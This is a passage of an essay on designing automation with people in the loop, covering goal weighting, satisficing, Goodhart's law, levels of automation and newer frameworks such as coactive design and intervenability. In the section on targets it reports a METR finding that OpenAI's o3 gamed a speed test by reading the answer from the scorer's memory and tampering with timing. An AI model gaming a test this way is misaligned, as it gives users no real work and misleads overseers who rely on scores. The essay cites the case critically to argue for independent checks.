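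The other answer is that people should choose the goals. In the essay from the 1980s, Sheridan described computers taking over sensing and acting and beginning to take over planning. He thought the last human role might be "deciding on value", and knew nobody who claimed that a computer could do that. At a later roundtable held by the Volpe Center, a research center of the US Department of Transportation, the moderator asked how good automation has to be, and Sheridan similarly replied that people would make that judgment.

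This is less convincing today as a claim about ability, because a language model can produce a sensible, weighted list of goals for a port in seconds. A better argument is that people have a right to choose the goals because they have to live with the results, even if a machine could predict their choice.

That argument doesn't settle which people should choose the goals. An owner who sets a throughput target for a port with no other people in it is a human choosing goals, and so is a board that approves a machine-written list of goals in 15 seconds. People who set goals need time, information and the power to refuse, much like people who review a machine's decisions. They should also include those who will bear the consequences. *Function allocation in complex systems* recommends dividing the work openly and early in the design, and involving many of the people concerned, including the system's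 users.

### Where the other principles conflict

Designers also need goals when two of the other principles conflict. Showing an operator every minor fault keeps them fully informed but adds to their workload. A hard dose limit on an infusion pump prevents some errors but takes the final decision away from a nurse whose patient needs an unusual dose.

Making work easier can also conflict with keeping operators in practice. Suppose an airline makes 10,000 landings a year, and automatic landing is unavailable for 100 of them. A landing is hard enough to need an inspection:

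- once in 1,000 automatic landings
- 4 times in 1,000 manual landings by pilots who practice
- 20 times in 1,000 manual landings by pilots who do not.

The airline could automate every landing it can, or have pilots fly one in ten of those landings by hand.

| Hard landings per year | Automate whenever possible | Fly one in ten by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Automation available | 9.9 | 12.9 |
| Automation unavailable | 2.0 | 0.4 |
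| Total | 11.9 | 13.3 |

If the goal is the fewest hard landings, the airline should automate. But a hard landing may be more dangerous when the automation is unavailable, because something else may have failed too. If each of those landings counts as more than about 1.9 ordinary hard landings, practice is the better policy. Even if the airline measures every figure in the table, it can't choose a policy until it decides how much worse those landings are.

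Billings found similar conflicts among the qualities he wanted in automation. Following a suggestion by Boeing's Delmar Fadden, he arranged ten of these qualities in pairs, where more of one may mean less of the other. For example, automation that adapts to circumstances is harder to predict.

Billings describes an incident in which a wide-body airliner's tail struck the runway on landing. None of the pilots had noticed that the autopilot was still on, in a mode that let them steer through it. Some airlines disabled this mode on new aircraft, giving up some adaptability so that crews had fewer options to keep track of. Billings thought that the only way to be sure of such a compromise was to have pilots of differing skill try the whole system, in flight or in a simulator. He admitted that this is expensive and often happens late, when the manufacturer is under pressure to deliver. A trial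 can show what each compromise achieves, but the airline still has to decide which result it prefers.

### When the choice depends on a weight

A common way to combine several goals is to score each design on each goal, multiply the scores by weights that add up to 1, and add the results. Suppose the port can't yet run its cranes without people. In design A, an operator approves every lift. In design B, one operator supervises four cranes. A scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for throughput, and B scores 0.7 and 0.8. If safety has weight *w*, then:

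- A's total is 0.9*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*), or 0.5 + 0.4*w*
- B's total is 0.7*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), or 0.8 − 0.1*w*.

A is better only if 0.5*w* is greater than 0.3, which means that *w* must be greater than 0.6.

| Weight on safety | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Even if they agree on every measurement, a manager who gives safety a weight of 0.5 will choose design B, and a safety officer who gives it 0.7 will choose design A.

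Even an agreed weight may not be enough to determine the choice, because its effect depends on the scale. Suppose a throughput score of 1 originally meant 1,000 containers a day. If someone redefines it as 800, which is what B achieves, B's score rises to 1 and A's to 0.625. Safety now needs a weight above about 0.65 for A to be better. With a weight of 0.63, the port would choose A on the old scale and B on the new one, although neither design has changed.

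Asking people for their weights is also unreliable. Economists combine several goals into utility, a single number for how good an outcome is. Sheridan noted that psychologists had cast doubt on this method. For example, in a 1981 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs for a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred to save 200 for certain rather than gamble on saving everyone. When the same options were described by how many would die, most preferred the gamble.

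Experts may not even agree on whether something is good or bad. In 1984, Sheridan surveyed twenty specialists from two international groups, one concerned with human-machine systems and the other with automation's social effects. According to a summary by Martin and colleagues, the human-machine group regarded human variation as a nuisance and the social-effects group regarded it as an asset, so they would score it in opposite ways.

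Sheridan used the term "open criteria" for goals that the people in the system supply. Analysts could once take a system's goals as given and measure performance against them. Elsewhere, Sheridan wrote that specialists would now have to infer the criteria on the spot. He thought open criteria made systems "essentially impossible to analyze and evaluate", because nobody could get the supervisor to specify them exactly.

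That conclusion is too strong. The port doesn't need an exact weight if everyone concerned would put it between 0.7 and 0.9, since A is better throughout that range. The port can also reject any design that scores lower than another on every goal. An analyst can therefore identify which disagreements affect the choice and ignore the rest.

Where the disagreement does matter, Martin and colleagues expect people to settle it by bargaining, within a company, within a country or internationally. Bargaining can produce a number that everyone accepts, but it favors whoever has the most power. The agreed weights may not reflect the interests of dockworkers who had no part in the bargaining.

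### Accepting what is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", as an alternative to finding the best option. The port would decide what is good enough on each goal, consider designs one at a time, and accept the first that meets all of these standards. If none did, it would have to keep looking or lower a standard.

Setting minimum levels can lead to a design that no weighting would choose. Suppose that in design C, an operator approves only the lifts that pass near people, and that C scores 0.78 for safety and 0.62 for throughput. Whatever the weight, either A or B has a higher total than C. But if the port requires at least 0.75 for safety and 0.6 for throughput, only C passes. Minimum levels prevent a very good result on one goal from making up for a poor one on another, as it can in a weighted total.

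Satisficing also suits problems too complex for a computer to find the best answer. Sheridan's *Humans and Automation* discusses how people and machines can look for good-enough solutions together, according to a review by Alex Andrew. For example, a computer could generate hundreds of crane schedules, and a planner could stop at the first one acceptable to both the crews and the shipping companies.

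A port that can compare every design could instead set minimum levels and then choose the best design that meets them. Aircraft certification uses such a minimum. Manufacturers must show that a failure likely to destroy an airliner has a probability of roughly one in a billion or less per hour of flight, and they cannot make up for a higher risk by saving fuel.

Envelope protection applies the same idea in flight. *Automation and the Human*, the Volpe Center's summary of a roundtable, describes human-centered automation of vehicles in similar terms. With fixed limits, the automation doesn't need to calculate how much risk a sharp turn is worth.

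Minimum levels still require a judgment about values. If the port lowered its safety requirement to 0.7, B would pass as well as C, and a port that wanted the highest throughput would choose B. However, people can discuss the least safety they would accept more easily than a weight of 0.6. The disadvantage is that a design that scores 0.749 for safety can fail while one that scores 0.751 passes, even if the first moves twice as many containers. If no design meets every minimum, someone has to decide which goal comes first. Andrew's review lists this among the situations in which a person may need to take over from an automatic system.

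### Meeting a target but missing its purpose

An explicit objective can also be the wrong one. In 2000, the British government set a target for patients in England to be able to see a family doctor within 48 hours. Some practices met it by refusing to book appointments more than two days ahead. A patient who wanted to come the following week had to call again nearer the time and hope to get through. When a member of a television audience told Prime Minister Tony Blair about this in 2005, he seemed surprised.

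The target may still have helped people who needed a doctor quickly. But it applied to the time between booking and appointment, while its purpose was to let patients see a doctor when they needed to. A short wait was probably a fair sign of good access before the target, but the target gave practices a reason to shorten the wait in ways that didn't improve access. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

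Automation can fail to serve the purpose of an instruction even without any such incentive. Sheridan cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who compared computers to the golem of Jewish legend because a computer does what its program specifies, which may not be what its users want. The autopilot's unwanted climb on Asiana 214 is an example.

Developers who train AI face a similar problem, because they often reward a model for its score on an imperfect test of success. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, it wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timing. This code would have received an excellent score without giving the user a faster program.

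Designers still need explicit objectives, because they cannot detect failure against a vague goal. But these cases show that someone should separately check whether the purpose is being met, preferably with a measure that does not affect anyone's pay or a model's training. The port, for example, could require fewer than two reported injuries per 100,000 lifts. Managers could meet that target by making the cranes safer or by discouraging people from reporting injuries. If reports fell by half but the local clinic treated as many injured dockworkers as before, the port would know that the cranes were no safer.

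## Newer frameworks that aim to replace the list

The port could keep adding checks and conditions like these to every principle on Sheridan's list. Some researchers prefer to start from a different idea, such as a second scale for human control or an analysis of what people and machines need from each other. A designer who adopts one of these approaches still has to know which task and person it suits, how much time that person has, and what result to measure.

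### Shneiderman's two axes

On the usual scale of levels, more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this trade-off and gives automation and human control an axis each:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Elevator, phone camera |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

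Designers should often aim for the top right. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for shaky hands. The user sees the picture before taking it and can tap a face on the screen to refocus if the camera has focused on a bush.

Shneiderman also compares four ways to give a hospital patient pain relief. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation or control. A pump that sets doses from body sensors adds automation, but the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger gives the patient control, and the pump typically blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes after each one. Shneiderman prefers a design that keeps the trigger but lets software choose a safe dose, while staff in a control center monitor hundreds of pumps.

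This works because the patient decides when to ask for a dose and the pump decides how much to give. The trade-off remains within a single decision. Suppose each dose is 1 milligram, the pump blocks further doses for 8 minutes, and it allows at most 20 milligrams in four hours. A patient who presses as often as possible will receive the last dose after 152 minutes and then nothing for almost an hour and a half. A designer can't tell from the two axes whether that patient has high control. Shneiderman accepts that researchers still need objective measures of control and automation for particular tasks.

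It also matters that the right person presses the trigger. The trigger is safe partly because a patient who has had too much medicine falls asleep and stops pressing. A well-meaning relative who presses it for a sleeping patient removes that protection.

Shneiderman's more detailed design rules are easier to check. They include showing the machine's state continuously, confirming each action and making actions reversible. An inspector could press the pump's trigger and see whether the display confirms the press. Shneiderman supports the framework with examples of familiar products, but not with an experiment comparing designs made with and without it.

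### When the machine has to act first

Shneiderman's goal of combining high human control with high automation applies only to tasks slow enough for a person to intervene. He accepts that airbags, antilock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons don't allow time for this, and asks for extensive testing and monitoring instead. An airbag, for example, has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, which is too fast for a driver to approve.

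The American Patriot air defense system is a harder case because it can be either an acceptable use of automation or a dangerous one. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that it successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring it. It also attacked an unacceptable number of friendly targets because it misclassified what it was tracking. Shneiderman blames excessive autonomy for two of these attacks, on friendly aircraft, yet also lists defensive weapons among the systems that must act without a person.

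The time available helps to separate the two. In March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both people on board. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. An army could allow automatic firing only when trained crews would not have enough time to decide. But the system's classification of the target would determine whether automatic firing was allowed, so the army would first have to measure how often the system mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles.

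### Designing by interdependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from the ways in which people and robots depend on each other. For each step of a task, the designer asks who can do it, who could help, and what that help requires. Some help is essential, as when a robot cannot open a door. Other help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, such as a warning that it has started to rain. Either way, the designer considers three properties:

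- **Observability:** each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state, knowledge and surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each can rely on the other's actions when planning its own.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does.

One of their examples is a robot that can avoid obstacles but sometimes misjudges whether it can drive through one. A person could help it decide:

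| Question about this step | Answer |
|---|---|
| What must the person observe? | The obstacle |
| What must the person be able to predict? | That the robot will ask for help before going on |
| What must the person be able to direct? | Whether the robot drives through |

In 2001, the roboticist Terrence Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

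An inspector can check a finished robot for observability, predictability and directability, but these properties do not guarantee that the arrangement will work. Suppose each robot asks 20 questions an hour and a person needs 15 seconds to answer one. Each robot then takes five minutes of the person's time an hour, so 12 robots would take all of it. Questions would queue and some robots would go ahead without an answer, even though every robot had passed inspection. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough of each property rather than as much as possible. To decide how much is enough, a designer needs a time limit and an acceptable error rate.

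They used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which people remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The team first recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it. This often failed, because the robot could not detect whether it was holding the hose and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let the operator approve each step, and finally also change, repeat or skip steps.

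In five attempts at the hose task, the team ran about 50 of these recorded sequences. Half needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all of them. The operator gave 99 percent of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1 percent by controlling the robot's joints individually. Three of the five attempts needed those joint commands and would have failed if a designer had removed the rarely used controls to simplify the screen.

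The team left balancing to the robot because the contest imposed a network delay of at least half a second. By the four-delays rule for control loops, that delay alone would limit even an operator who reacted instantly to corrections below 0.5 hertz. So analyzing interdependence still requires the same facts about speed as applying the principle of keeping a person in the loop.

The team came first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is better evidence than most design frameworks have, but it is not a controlled test. The winners may have had better engineers or better walking software, and Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have produced the same features without their method. A stronger test would randomly assign similar teams to different methods and compare their robots.

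### The dispute over levels of automation

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had already criticized the scale of levels, objecting that methods from function allocation to supervisory control all used it as their benchmark.

Jamieson and Skraaning report that some practitioners have given up on levels too. Several airlines began with policies that ranked their cockpit automation in levels, but dropped the ranking after trying it in training and in service. Pilots use the autopilot, the autothrottle and other functions in different combinations, and nobody can say whether flying with only the autopilot is a higher level than flying with only the autothrottle. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, an engineer whose group had spent several meetings on the scale asked whether anyone found it useful, and nobody said yes.

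Levels of automation also leave some design questions unanswered. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether the crew should deal with many automatic systems separately or through one that represented them all, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance in research on levels.

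The engineering professor David Kaber has acknowledged several criticisms of the scale, including, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. But he defended the scale, arguing that levels are handy, that researchers have nothing better to offer designers, and that the car industry has adopted them. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep a theory that predicts poorly. They added that the car industry's standard excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. But they accept that levels may give useful predictions for simple work, and the meta-analysis of 18 studies supports this.

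The scale is still convenient for describing a single function, such as whether a machine waits for approval. But it is a poor way to predict how well the arrangement will work, because it leaves out conditions such as how long a person has to decide. A benefits official with 14 seconds to approve each claim and one with four minutes are both at level 5.

### Fourteen rules for joint activity

In December 2025, Jalaeian and colleagues published fourteen rules of thumb for machines that share work with people. The rules cover noticing events, making sense of them, adapting, comparing perspectives and coordinating. A reviewer rates a design on each rule from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied) and writes down the reason.

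Some of the rules are specific enough for a reviewer to find a fault before an accident. One requires a display to show the automation's current mode, what the automation does in that mode, and when it will change modes. The "HOLD" label on Asiana 214 did not explain what the autothrottle did in that mode, so a reviewer following the rule would have had reason to score the display low.

Other rules need a qualification. One implies that people should be able to do the task, if necessary, without making full use of the automation. That is reasonable for planning a flight, but no driver can do the work of antilock brakes. The brakes would therefore fail this rule unless the reviewer defined the task as stopping the car by any means, so one reviewer could score them 1 and another 5.

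So far, comments from the 21 practitioners who tried the rules have helped improve the wording. The next step could be to have ten reviewers rate the same 20 cockpit displays, then count how often crews misread each display in a simulator. If the reviewers agreed and crews misread the low-scoring displays more often, manufacturers would have a cheap way to find faults early.

### Pausing a machine without switching it off

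Herrmann proposes "intervenability" as a design requirement in a book chapter posted as a preprint in July 2026. An intervention changes an automatic system's behavior for a limited time or a single case, whereas an emergency stop ends the process and a reconfiguration changes the system permanently.

Emergency brake assistants in trucks show why the difference matters. An assistant may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the highway just ahead of the truck, so some drivers switch it off near junctions and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it switches itself back on and signals that it is active again.

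Suppose a company's 200 trucks each pass five such junctions a day. If drivers forget to switch the assistant back on 2 percent of the time, and then drive for four hours without it, forgetting alone leaves the trucks unprotected for a combined 80 hours a day. If the assistant instead paused for one minute at every junction, the total would be about 17 hours a day, and drivers wouldn't have to remember to switch it back on.

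An inspector can check whether the assistant turns back on by itself, whether the driver can tell when a pause begins and ends, and whether the truck records each pause. Herrmann also sorts interventions into six levels of mental effort, from a simple pause to changes that affect several connected processes. These levels come from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from measurements.

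Herrmann found single features of this kind, such as the party mode on a heating system, but no complete intervention interface to test. He adds that laboratory tests are difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that researchers cannot anticipate or reproduce.

The trucks, however, pass 1,000 junctions a day, which would soon provide enough data. But Herrmann would reconfigure an assistant that needs pausing that often, for instance so that it uses location data to adjust itself near junctions. Intervention therefore best suits uncommon problems, which are also the hardest to test.

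### A loop that includes design and governance

Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, extends "the loop" to cover a system's whole life, from requirements and design to operation and governance. People are in this loop when they define what the system is for, train it, evaluate it or override it. Xu adds wider loops for the organization, groups of connected systems, and society.

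The extension makes sense because operators often cannot correct decisions that others made earlier, such as Boeing's decision to leave MCAS out of the 737 MAX manuals. Giving someone the authority to reject those manuals might have helped more than adding another switch to the cockpit.

But people write the requirements for every automatic system, so under this definition every system has a human in the loop. Companies could then use the phrase even more loosely than the companies Wilson and colleagues accuse of humanwashing. Someone who approved a design in 2024 cannot stop a wrong decision in 2026 unless they still have access, information and authority. A company should therefore specify which loop it means and what each person in it can change.

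Xu also describes a five-stage maturity model, which runs from unsystematic individual efforts to continuous improvement across an organization. At the fourth stage, an organization monitors measures such as fairness audits and incident reports. An auditor could check these, but a company could file every report on time and still sell a confusing pump, because the measures describe the organization and not the finished product.

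Xu's account is conceptual, and Xu acknowledges that principles such as fairness and transparency are hard to turn into working requirements. A hospital could test the wider loop by tracing 50 reports of pump problems to see whether they led to changes. It might require the manufacturer to answer each report within 30 days, then check whether the problems the manufacturer claimed to have fixed happened again.

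### Whether the operator is the right center

A more basic objection is that designers should not center their work on the operator at all. In 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed treating a person and a machine as one "joint cognitive system" and judging what the two achieve together. In a 2005 essay, Don Norman, who had helped popularize human-centered design, called it potentially harmful. He thought designers should study activities instead, because a product that fits one group of people too closely can be worse for others. People willingly learn difficult tools, such as musical instruments, if they suit the activity.

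The Überlingen collision supports this objection. The controller's instruction to one crew conflicted with the instruction from that crew's collision avoidance system. A designer who studied only one cockpit could have improved its display without finding this conflict. An analysis of the joint system would have covered both crews, both collision avoidance systems and the controller, including what each could observe about the others.

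Researchers disagree about whether the machine in a joint system is a teammate. Johnson and colleagues want robots to work more like teammates, but Shneiderman insists that computers are neither teammates nor collaborators. Xu accepts that AI can be both a tool and a collaborator, as long as people lead and keep final authority. The label matters less to a designer than who has to follow whose instructions. For example, pilots normally have to obey a collision avoidance system, even though it isn't really a colleague.

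One problem with designing for the joint system is that someone has to decide where the system ends. An airline might include the crew and the aircraft but leave out the air traffic controller or the people who live under the flight path. Another problem is that a joint system can perform well while its operators suffer. A warehouse might ship more parcels by having software set every worker's pace, and a designer who measured only parcels would miss the injuries and the boredom.

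The operator therefore still needs separate attention, even if the design doesn't center on them. An aviation authority could put two crews and a controller in linked simulators and give them 100 conflicts, some with contradictory instructions. It could require them to keep the aircraft safely apart in at least 99, and separately limit how many aircraft the controller handles at once. If they failed, the recordings would show who lacked what information, and for how long.
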